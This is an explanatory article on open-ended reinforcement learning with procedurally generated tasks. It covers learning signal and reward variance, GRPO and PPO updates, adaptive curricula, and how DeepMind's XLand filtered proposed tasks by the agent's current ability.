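# Open-ended learning on procedurally generated tasks, and whether agents keep improving

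## What is open-ended training on generated tasks?

In open-ended training on generated tasks, an AI agent practises on problems produced by a computer program rather than a human designer. The program can generate millions or billions of different problems, and in many systems it changes what it generates as the agent improves. The aim is an agent that can handle problems it never met in training. Earlier game-playing systems mostly lacked this ability. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, beat world-champion programs but had to train separately for each game. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a shortage of training tasks was one of the main reasons such agents stayed narrow. To address this, DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world with billions of generated tasks.

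A task is one problem for the agent, consisting of a starting situation and a rule for assigning reward. Much of the literature uses "level" or "environment instance" for the same thing.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is often zero. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in situation s. In modern work, a neural network computes it. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, and many systems give later rewards slightly less weight. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

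For example, *TRACED* (2025), a paper on choosing training tasks, describes a version of a maze task in which the agent sees only a 5×5 patch of the maze around it. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it has 250 steps to find the goal. Reaching the goal after T steps earns a reward of 1 − T/250, so an agent that takes 50 steps earns 0.8 and one that never arrives earns 0.

The value function is the return that the agent can expect from a given situation onward if it keeps its present policy. A network learns to estimate it. Suppose the estimate at the start of a maze is 0.4 and the agent then earns 0.8. Its actions turned out better than expected, and the size of that surprise is their advantage, written Â. A policy-gradient update adjusts the network's weights θ in the direction

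ĝ = average of ∇θ log πθ(a|s) · Â

which makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. If every attempt in a batch goes exactly as expected, all the advantages are zero and the update has nothing to strengthen. The learning signal is the information in a batch of attempts that tells the algorithm which behaviour to strengthen.

Most studies of game and physics agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of attempts, makes several passes of updates over that batch, and then repeats the process. Repeated updates on the same data can change the policy too much, so PPO tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each action. Once that ratio has moved more than a set amount (20%,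 for example) in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit.

### From a few settings to a huge task space

Procedural generation means creating content by algorithm. A simple maze generator needs two settings, the side length of a square grid and the number of walls. It places the walls at random and puts the start and the goal on free tiles. With a side of 5 and five walls, there are 53,130 possible wall layouts. With a side of 15 and 60 walls, there are more than 10^55. An agent could train on billions of these larger mazes and would almost certainly never meet the same one twice. A generator's task space is the set of all tasks it can produce. *Emergent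 Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "free parameters" for features like the wall positions, which the designer specifies without fixing their values.

An agent can memorise a sequence of turns for a single maze but not for each of 10^55 mazes, so to do well across them it has to respond to the walls in front of it. *HRM-Agent* (2025), a study of agents in mazes with doors that open and close, argues that having many possible mazes makes it less likely that the agent has learned a best path for each, and more likely that it has learned a general way of finding paths.

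Experiments support the first half of this argument. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained an agent on one human-designed level of a simplified Zelda game. It scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but did worse than an agent acting at random on three of the four other human-designed levels. On unseen generated levels of the highest difficulty it scored 0.51, while an agent trained on generated levels for the same number of steps scored 3.56. Agents can need many training tasks to generalize. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built 16 generated games, known as Procgen, and trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as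 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

The second half, general skill, is more doubtful, because a generator can produce a huge number of tasks that differ little from one another. In Frogs, a road-crossing game, the best agent trained by Justesen and colleagues won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. It had overfitted to the generator rather than to a single level. Similarly, none of the 10^55 mazes above contains a locked door, so an agent could master them all without learning to use a key.

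### Fixed sampling, adaptive curricula and held-out tests

The simplest way to choose which generated tasks the agent gets is domain randomisation, or fixed sampling, which draws tasks from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the agent can do. For the maze, this might mean picking a random wall count between 0 and 60 for every episode.

An adaptive curriculum changes the training tasks in response to the agent's current performance. Justesen and colleagues used a very simple rule. Their generators have a difficulty setting between 0 and 1, which starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by the same amount after each loss. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a more elaborate scheme, in which OpenAI trained a robot hand by generating simulated environments of steadily increasing difficulty. Dennis and colleagues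 named the wider family of methods unsupervised environment design (UED). These methods differ mainly in how they pick tasks, for instance by regret (how far the agent falls short of the best achievable return) or by learnability (a score that peaks on tasks the agent solves half the time).

Adaptation creates a feedback loop in which the agent's results determine its next tasks, and those tasks determine how the agent develops. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same curriculum rule can therefore produce different training tasks for different learners. Under fixed sampling, the agent's experience also shifts as it improves, because a better policy reaches new parts of each maze, but the mix of mazes stays the same.

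Researchers test what an agent has learned on held-out tasks, which they keep out of training. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no practice on those tasks beforehand. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish between test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, like fresh mazes from the same generator, and test tasks from a different one, like the mazes that Dennis and colleagues designed by hand. Good results on tasks from the same distribution rule out memorised solutions, but it takes tasks from a different distribution to reveal that an agent has overfitted to its generator. Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the training return minus the test return. An agent can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that acts at random, for example, does equally badly on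 training and test tasks and has a gap of zero, so Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at the test score itself.

Training scores can mislead badly without such a test. Cobbe and colleagues let agents play Procgen levels in a fixed order, advancing after each success. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. Shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games.

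### What "open-ended" means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, formally define open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, and an observer tries to predict them. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artefacts are novel and learnable. ℓ(t,T) is the observer's expected error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts.

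- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t,T′) > ℓ(t,T). Something less predictable always lies ahead.
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′,T) < ℓ(t,T). Seeing more of the history always makes a given artefact easier to predict.

A television showing random static lacks novelty, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the static has nothing left to discover. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it is not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The papers of a productive research laboratory can be both novel and learnable, because a student from elsewhere finds each line of work increasingly surprising, yet reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones.

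By this standard, a maze generator with fixed settings is much like the static, no matter how many new mazes it can still produce. Successive versions of the agent are more interesting artefacts, and the observer's task is then to predict what the next version will be able to do. Hughes and colleagues apply this test to AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a second version of XLand. They consider it open-ended for about one month of training, after which novelty starts to level off because of limits in the task space and in the size of the agent's network.

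The definition depends heavily on the choice of observer. It is also strict, because every extra observation has to reduce the error, though Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which this only has to be likely. The definition does not refer to test scores. Other authors use the term more loosely. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), the technical paper on XLand, describes an open-ended process as one that changes the training tasks and objectives "such that the agent never stops learning". This description does not specify what counts as learning.

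### Four meanings of "the agent keeps learning"

In the weakest sense, an agent keeps learning as long as its training batches still provide a learning signal. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) measure this in *RLVE*. They train language models on verifiable environments, which are programs that generate problems, such as arrays to sort, and check the answers automatically. The model attempts each problem several times, and the researchers record the share of problems on which the attempts earn different rewards. A problem that the model always solves or never solves provides no signal, because no attempt scores better than another. A high share means that the network's weights will keep changing, but not necessarily that the agent is improving. An agent that repeatedly forgot and relearned the same skill would also have plenty of signal.

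The phrase can also mean that the training tasks grow harder. In the sorting environment of Zeng and colleagues, a higher difficulty level means a longer array, and the top level rises by one whenever the model gets at least 90% of its attempts at that level right. A rising top level is good evidence of improvement if the difficulty scale is sound, and Zeng and colleagues built theirs so that solving a harder problem implies being able to solve the easier ones. Cruder scales are common. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language-model agent on tasks that a second language model writes, and uses the length of the agent's responses as a stand-in for difficulty. Response length grew from 137 to 204 tokens (word fragments) by the sixth round of training, but longer responses don't necessarily mean harder problems. Even a sound scale covers only one kind of task, so a model that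 sorts longer and longer arrays may not be getting better at anything else.

Rising performance on held-out tasks is stronger evidence. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments and drew a fixed test of 2,500 problems from those 50. Saturation, also called a plateau or stagnation, is the point after which more training no longer improves performance on held-out tasks. A score on a fixed test stops rising once the agent solves every problem in it, even though the agent may still be learning other things.

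Finally, an agent may show new kinds of behaviour. This comes closest to Hughes and colleagues' definition, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. For example, Stooke and colleagues report trial-and-error experimentation and simple tool use in their agents. DeepMind cautioned that such behaviours often looked accidental, though they occurred consistently.

High training scores don't always carry over to harder levels. In Boulderdash, a digging game, an agent using the adaptive rule of Justesen and colleagues scored highly during training. But it stopped winning once the difficulty setting reached 0.2, so it practised only on easy levels. On the hardest generated levels it later scored 4.86, while an agent trained at full difficulty from the start scored 8.32.

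Training scores are a poor guide here because an adaptive curriculum holds them roughly constant by design. Let p be the agent's success rate, the probability that it solves a given task. Under the rule of Justesen and colleagues, the expected change in difficulty after one episode is

0.01p − 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01(2p − 1)

which is zero when p is one half. If the agent wins more often than that, the tasks get harder until it no longer does. If it wins less often, they get easier. An improving agent therefore wins about half its episodes while the difficulty climbs. An agent that has stopped improving also wins about half, at a steady difficulty, and so does a deteriorating agent, at a falling one. Away from the two ends of the difficulty scale, the success curves of all three look much the same.

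Guo and colleagues designed their method to hold the agent's success rate steady, by giving the model that writes the tasks its highest reward when the agent succeeds exactly half the time. The agent's success rate on these tasks started at 0.138, rose towards one half and then stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 for most of training. The trained agent averaged 53.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the model it started from, so an agent can improve substantially while its success rate stays flat. Its score on validation problems rose and then levelled off during training, but the success rate showed neither the rise nor the plateau.

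Fixed sampling avoids this problem because the mix of tasks never changes. A lasting rise in training success is therefore a real improvement on that mix, and if every episode uses a new maze, training success is almost a held-out test on the same generator. Under an adaptive curriculum, researchers can use the record of difficulty settings to tell the improving agent from the stalled one, but only on the generator's own scale. To find out whether the improvement extends beyond that scale, they need a set of held-out tasks that the curriculum cannot change.

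## Why do tasks that are too easy or too hard stop learning?

A task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure provides no learning signal if the agent always or never solves it, and a very weak one if the agent almost always or almost never does.

### The signal from one task

Let r be the reward for one attempt and p the agent's success rate on the task. The average of r is p. Because r is either 0 or 1, r² equals r, so the average of r² is also p, and the variance of the reward is

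Var(r) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Some curricula use this variance as a learnability score.

The same expression appears in the update. Let g₊ be the average of ∇θ log πθ over successful attempts and g₋ the average over failed ones. The gradient of the success rate is then

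∇θ p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋)

The bracketed term compares what the agent does when it succeeds with what it does when it fails. If that difference stays the same size, the update at p = 0.01 is about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5.

This formula averages over endless attempts, whereas a real batch contains only a few. Many language-model projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem G times. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, which many versions then divide by the group's standard deviation. With two successes in eight attempts, each success has an advantage of 0.75 before that division and each failure −0.25. With eight successes or eight failures, every advantage is zero. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group is informative with probability

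1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For G = 8, the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure is about 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.57 at p = 0.9, 0.08 at p = 0.01 and 0.008 at p = 0.001. Larger groups are more likely to contain both. Increasing the group from 8 attempts to 64 raises the probability at p = 0.01 from 0.08 to 0.47, but it takes eight times the computation, and on average only one attempt in a hundred still succeeds.

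Informative groups also produce updates of different sizes. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the update from a group of G attempts with k successes is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts, this expression equals 0.33 with one success and 0.5 with four.

A group without any signal can still change the network's weights slightly. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, and that this penalty remains when the advantages are zero. It pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, regardless of whether that helps solve the task.

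### A pool of 1,000 tasks

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, the agent solves most tasks either almost always or almost never. It attempts each task eight times early in training and eight times again later.

| Number of tasks | Success rate, early | Informative groups, early | Success rate, later | Informative groups, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.001 | 3.6 | 0.01 | 34.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 0.5 | 99.2 |
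| 50 | 0.5 | 49.6 | 0.9 | 28.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 57.0 | 0.99 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 2.4 | 0.999 | 2.4 |
| Total: 1,000 | | 120 | | 173 |

Under uniform sampling, only 12% of the early groups are informative, so about 7,000 of the 8,000 attempts are wasted. Later, 83% are still wasted.

The tasks that are useful for learning change as the agent improves. Early on, 107 of the 120 informative groups come from the 150 tasks with success rates of 0.5 and 0.9. If a designer kept only those 150 tasks, 71% of the groups would be informative at first, but only 24% would be once the agent had improved. By then, most of the signal comes from 100 tasks that the agent almost never solved before. Zeng and colleagues observed the same shift in array sorting, where some challenging problems became too easy while others came within reach.

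Measured waste is lower than in this pool, but still large. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on 17,398 maths problems with uniform sampling and groups of eight. Over the whole run, 45.8% of groups were informative for the smaller model and 53.4% for the larger one. On logic puzzles the shares were 37.2% and 42.8%. They also tried favouring problems that a short trial run suggested would soon give mixed results. This raised the smaller model's share of informative groups on maths to 60.7%, but its benchmark accuracy rose only from 37.7% to 39.5%. Removing waste therefore helps, but a large gain in informative groups may bring only a small gain in skill.

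### Solved tasks and unsolved tasks

The formulas treat tasks that are too easy and too hard alike, but the two call for different responses. If the agent reliably solves a task, the designer can drop it and use the attempts on other tasks. But the agent may then forget the skill, and nobody will notice if it never meets the task again. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) therefore samples tasks on which the success rate is changing quickly in either direction, so that the agent gets more practice at skills it is losing. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that some forgetting is unavoidable when successive tasks have different optimal network weights. The proof assumes smooth, strongly convex loss functions, which neural networks generally do not have, so the result is only suggestive for them.

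An unsolved task is harder to judge. It may be impossible, like a maze whose goal is walled off. It may be out of reach for now but solvable once the agent has learned something else. Or the agent may already have the necessary skills but never try the right sequence of actions. In all three cases the agent scores zero on every attempt, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart. A program can check whether a maze has an open path to the goal, but many task spaces have no such test.

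The record of an agent's attempts at a task is also often too short to show how hard the task is for that agent. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail eight times in a row in about 6% of cases. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 218 maths problems that an earlier selection rule had excluded because they earned no reward in training. When the model later had 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 116 of them at least once. The paper also compared the sets of problems that the same model solved at most 10% of the time in two separate evaluations. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap between the two sets was 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper estimates that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem, far more than is practical in most training runs.

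Even many failed attempts don't show that a task is too hard to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, gave a language model a family of programming puzzles that it never solved in 128 attempts. After they changed the reward for the first part of training, it learned to solve nearly all of them. With the same change, it still solved none of the puzzles in a harder family. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that reformulating hard problems made as many as 18.9% of them solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. A designer who permanently discards every task with no successes will therefore lose some useful ones.

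Keeping them all may also limit learning. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared training checkpoints and found that models did worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (a correlation of −0.86). Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation does not establish that the failures held learning back.

### Vanishing gradients in reinforcement fine-tuning

Is the difficulty only that the agent fails to find good answers, or would learning be slow even with perfect exploration? Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, studied this question for pretrained language models that then learn from rewards. They proved that for a single input x with expected reward V(x),

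‖∇θ V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lγ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output, γ measures how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The bound holds for graded rewards as well as for 0 and 1. When σ is close to zero the gradient must be small, even if the average reward is far below the best possible. The same is true at the start of each round of PPO updates.

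In three of seven text-generation datasets, Razin and colleagues found many inputs on which the pretrained model's rewards were both low and nearly constant. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards of these inputs less than those of others. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, affected inputs more evenly. Poor exploration could still have explained the difference, so they built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their guesses over several labels, and then, for some examples, rewarded only a label outside that set. Although the exact gradient accounted for every label, reinforcement learning could not achieve high reward on those examples in a reasonable time. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, the time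 reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, so if σ is ten times smaller, learning takes at least a hundred times as long. The time supervised fine-tuning needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ.

On a question-answering dataset, the standard method reached a training reward of 0.101. The obvious remedies, which were higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output, all lowered it. A higher learning rate enlarges the whole update, so inputs with little signal still contribute little relative to the others. A round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised the reward to 0.537. With examples for only 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, the model reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full round. The models were small by current standards, but the proof does not depend on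 their size.

The reward function can also be the cause. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows as reward variance falls, at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, which are networks that score answers. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, and the language model improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. Reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the first-epoch gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy still mattered over longer runs, because models trained on an inaccurate reward eventually stopped improving on the true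 one and sometimes got worse.

They also showed that a reward function can separate the likely answers of one model while giving nearly equal scores to those of another. Similarly, a task is too easy or too hard only for a particular agent at a particular point in its training, so a fixed label can't show whether the task will be useful.

### Partial credit, value estimates and transfer

The success rate p is enough to judge whether an agent can still learn from a task only when rewards are 0 or 1. In the maze task described earlier, a faster solution earns more, so an agent that always reaches the goal can still learn to get there sooner. Partial credit can also help when tasks are too hard. Sun and colleagues used puzzles that asked for programs to sort robots by their coloured tapes, with full reward only for passing every test case. Ordinary training made no progress. Rewarding the share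 of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. After a switch back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Partial credit had brought the model to the point where it occasionally produced a full solution. A curriculum could easily have dropped these puzzles before the success rate rose.

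Value functions also complicate this account, because they can provide a learning signal even when every attempt fails. GRPO compares attempts at one task with each other, whereas PPO usually compares each attempt with the estimate of a value network trained on many tasks. Suppose the network predicts a return of 0.5 on a new maze and the agent fails eight times. Every advantage is then about −0.5, which discourages what the agent did without indicating what would have worked. The network can also credit progress within a failed attempt. If reaching a certain kind of corridor led to the goal in other mazes, the network's estimate rises when the agent reaches one in this maze, even if the agent then runs out of time. The PPO proof by Razin and colleagues assumes an exact estimate for each input, so it does not cover estimates that use information from other mazes.

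Borrowed information is not always enough. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths in generated graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model solved none at first. Further attempts at the same graph also failed, so using them to estimate the value of each step gave zero everywhere. The researchers then estimated the values with a helper model that could solve about 65% of the graphs. This produced a signal for around half the steps, but the model being trained still failed and often ended up repeating characters. They suspect the helper behaved too differently from the model being trained.

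Adding easier tasks did work. When half the training graphs had only five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones with no change to the algorithm. The helper with 65% success had trained only on the small graphs, so its success rate on the large ones rose without any attempts at them. The formulas above treat each task separately, so they cannot describe this effect. In the invented pool, tasks at p = 0.001 supply almost no signal, so their rise to 0.01 would have to come mostly from practice on other tasks.

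Easier tasks have to teach skills that the harder task needs. Prakash and Buvanesh found that training on graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop. Graphs with five branches of two nodes also failed, because the model could solve them by lookup. A mixture of all the sizes worked, which suggests that designers don't need to know in advance which easy tasks will transfer. Sun and colleagues compared two intermediate puzzle families of similar difficulty. After practice on matching patterns, the model almost completely mastered the target puzzles, which also involved patterns, but practice on comparing numbers did not have this effect.

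*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when such transfer keeps learning going. It analyses a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on problems of different lengths, where length is the number of steps required in sequence. Beyond a critical length, the gradient for an untrained policy is exponentially small. But if the training mix contains a smooth range of lengths, progress on each length makes slightly longer problems learnable before the signal from the shorter ones runs out. Large gaps between lengths produce long plateaus followed by abrupt jumps. The paper's experiments on multiplying increasingly long numbers show the same pattern.

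Transfer can also be missing when the success rate looks adequate. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes hard maths problems that a model occasionally solves but barely improves on. Training on these problems updates the model in different directions than training on other problems, so practice on other problems helps little with them. Chakma and colleagues re-examined the claim and found that the model does improve on such problems, at about a third of the rate for comparable learnable ones. Part of the difference in direction was a measurement effect, because hard problems supply fewer correct attempts to average over. Matching the number of correct attempts narrowed the gap in similarity between easy and "unlearnable" problems from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5. The cause of the remaining gap is unknown.

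## How did XLand keep changing its training tasks?

XLand can generate far more tasks than any agent could attempt, and at any time most of them are too easy or too hard for the agent in training. DeepMind's 2021 system therefore used a filter that tested each proposed task and kept it only if it suited the agent's current ability. A population of agents trained side by side with different filter settings, and the settings that worked better spread through the population. DeepMind also periodically started new agents that learned from the best of the old ones.

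### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players.

The world is the starting state of a 3D scene. It has a rectangular landscape of tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between them, as well as movable objects and up to three players. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or another player from the scene for three seconds.

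The game gives each player a goal. Stooke and colleagues built all goals from four relations: near, on, see and hold. "Near", for example, means within one metre. Applying these relations to the objects, players and coloured floors gives 212 basic statements, called predicates, each of which is either true or false at any moment. A goal joins predicates with AND to form an option, and joins options with OR. For instance:

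(I hold the purple sphere AND I am near the yellow cube) OR (the black pyramid is on the orange floor)

Any predicate can also be negated with NOT. Hide and seek, for example, can be written as two goals, "I see the opponent" for the seeker and "NOT (the opponent sees me)" for the hider.

A player earns a reward of 1 for each timestep in which its goal is true and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, or two minutes, so the total reward lies between 0 and 900. The agent sees its own goal and a first-person view of the scene. It does not see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to work out from that view whether it has succeeded.

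Stooke and colleagues built the structure of goals into the agent's neural network, which they call the goal-attentive agent (GOAT). At each timestep, the network estimates the return from pursuing the whole goal and from pursuing each option alone. If it estimates a higher return for one option than for the whole goal, it shifts its attention to that option, because a player who may choose between A and B can do at least as well as one restricted to A.

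The co-players are other policies, which do not learn during the task. They can change a task completely, even when the world and the game stay the same. An agent that has to hold a purple sphere can simply walk over to it if the co-player stands idle, but it faces a different problem if the co-player grabs the sphere first or keeps using its gadget to remove the agent from the scene.

### Why smoothness matters as well as size

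Stooke and colleagues estimate that worlds of 9 by 9 tiles have more than 10^16 layouts in which a player can move freely around at least half of the area, counting rotations and mirror images as the same layout. If each goal has three options of three predicates, there are more than 10^37 different two-player games, assuming that a player can satisfy each predicate independently of the others.

Each agent trains on only a small fraction of the possible tasks. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, which used about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. The number of possible tasks therefore matters less than whether training on a few million of them improves performance on the rest.

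Smoothness makes that more likely. A task space is smooth if a small change to a task makes only a small change to its difficulty. An agent that can solve one task then has a fair chance of solving a slightly altered version, and a curriculum can move towards hard tasks in small steps. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, a smooth range of problem lengths helps for the same reason.

Stooke and colleagues measure the distance between two goals as the share of true/false combinations of their predicates in which one goal is rewarded and the other is not. For example, the goals "hold the purple sphere" and "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube" involve two predicates, which have four combinations. The first goal is rewarded in two of them and the second in only one of those two, so the distance is 0.25. In a one-player game, switching from the first goal to the second also raises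 exploration difficulty, the share of combinations in which no player is rewarded, by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. Stooke and colleagues prove that exploration difficulty never changes by more than the distance between the two games, and they prove a similar limit for how competitive a game is.

Stooke and colleagues tested the smoothness of the world space experimentally. They applied up to 30 small changes to each of a set of 9-by-9 worlds, then compared the change in the height of the tiles with the change in the lengths of the paths between them. Small changes in height went with small changes in path length. The space was also varied, since a modest number of edits was enough to turn one world into a very different one.

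The proofs about games are limited because they count combinations of predicates but not physical effort. In one of the paper's test tasks, the agent must place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. Only three predicates matter, so the task looks simple by this measure. But very few of the cubes' possible positions satisfy the goal, and finding one takes a lot of moving them around. Adding a single predicate can therefore make a task much harder in practice than the distance suggests.

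### Where the proposed tasks came from

The world generator fills a grid tile by tile and rules out any tile that would not fit its neighbours. To get worlds that were harder to navigate, Stooke and colleagues also evolved worlds alongside a separate agent, whose only goal was to get near a yellow object. Training began in a single open room. The program repeatedly altered an existing world and let the agent try the result 100 times. A new world entered training if the agent scored in at least one attempt but fewer than half, and left once the agent's results moved outside this range. As the agent improved, the worlds developed long routes, forks and hidden objects. Stooke and colleagues saved worlds from every stage, so their collection ran from simple to complex.

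Random combinations of predicates almost never produce a fully competitive game, in which the players can never earn reward at the same moment. The game generator therefore started from a random game and edited it step by step towards a chosen level of competition. The program also discarded any proposed training task that shared a world or a game with the tasks set aside for evaluation. Two games counted as the same if they differed only in the colours of their objects.

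### Three tests for a proposed task

Before a proposed task enters training, the learning agent plays it for ten episodes. A control policy, which picks its actions at random, plays another ten. The task has to pass three tests, where R is the return from one episode:

- **The agent rarely scores high:** Pr[R(agent) > m_s] < m_solved
- **The agent reliably beats the random policy:** Pr[R(agent) > R(random) + m_>] > m_>cont
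- **The random policy does badly:** average R(random) < m_cont

For example, Stooke and colleagues give the values m_s = 450 with m_solved = 0.1, m_> = 2 with m_>cont = 0.9, and m_cont = 5. Shares of ten episodes are always multiples of 0.1, so the agent must not exceed 450 in any of its ten episodes and must beat the random policy by more than 2 in all ten. The random policy must also average less than 5.

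The table applies these rules to three invented tasks.

| Invented task | Random policy's returns | Agent's returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a co-player's sight in a maze | 180 to 240, average 210 | 260 to 430 | Rejected, because the random policy does too well |
| Carry the yellow sphere up a ramp to the white floor | 0 in all ten episodes | 40 to 310 | Accepted |
| Bring two cubes together while a co-player tries to take one | 0 in all ten episodes | 0 in seven episodes, 30 to 90 in three | Rejected, because the agent beats the random policy in only three episodes |

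Suppose the agent then trains some more and the program proposes the same tasks again. On the sphere task, the agent's returns are now between 380 and 620, with four above 450, so the filter rejects the task as too easy. On the cube task, its returns are now all between 20 and 150, so the filter accepts the task. The training tasks have become harder without anyone labelling them as easy or hard.

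The comparison with a random policy checks that the agent's actions matter. In the maze, a player that moves at random stays out of sight much of the time, so a return of 300 is weak evidence of skill. Stooke and colleagues also mention comparing the agent with an earlier version of itself, which would show whether it had recently got better or worse at the task, but they did not do this in the paper.

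If any reward counts as success, a curriculum based on the learnability score p(1 − p) would rank the rejected cube task highly. The agent scores on that task 30% of the time, which gives a learnability of 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. This filter's example thresholds instead favour tasks on which the agent always earns something but never much. Such tasks exist only because XLand's returns run from 0 to 900. With all-or-nothing rewards, an agent that beat the random policy in all ten episodes would already have solved the task every time.

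Ten episodes also give only a rough estimate. An agent that beats the random policy 95% of the time has a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so the filter would wrongly reject about 40% of such tasks. If the agent exceeds 450 in 20% of episodes, the filter still has an 11% chance of counting the task as unsolved. More episodes would make the estimates more precise, but each proposal already takes 20 episodes, or 18,000 timesteps.

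The three tests use only returns, yet the training tasks changed considerably. Stooke and colleagues followed one agent from each population. From the third generation onwards, its co-players became stronger, its games became more competitive and its goals offered fewer options. The agent also had to change more predicates before it could earn any reward. Part of the increase in co-player strength must come from the pool of co-players, because each generation added a stronger player to it, but the tests still had to accept tasks that included those players.

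### Why fixed thresholds can cause stalling

An untrained agent may need different thresholds from an expert. It acts almost at random, so it will hardly ever beat a random policy in ten episodes out of ten, and the example thresholds would give it almost no training tasks. Stooke and colleagues began training with a much looser requirement for beating the random policy. The agent had to beat it by 7.5 in just one episode out of ten, and a task counted as solved only if the agent exceeded 375 in all ten.

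Loose thresholds slow learning once the agent is skilled. They let in many tasks that the agent already does well nine times out of ten, or on which it once got lucky.

Another drawback of a fixed limit on the agent's score is that the highest possible score varies widely between XLand tasks. Suppose the highest possible score is 850 on one task and 300 on another, and the limit is 450. The agent would stop practising the first task once it sometimes scored above 450, and might never find the faster route needed to reach 850. The second task would never count as solved, so the agent could keep practising it long after reaching 300.

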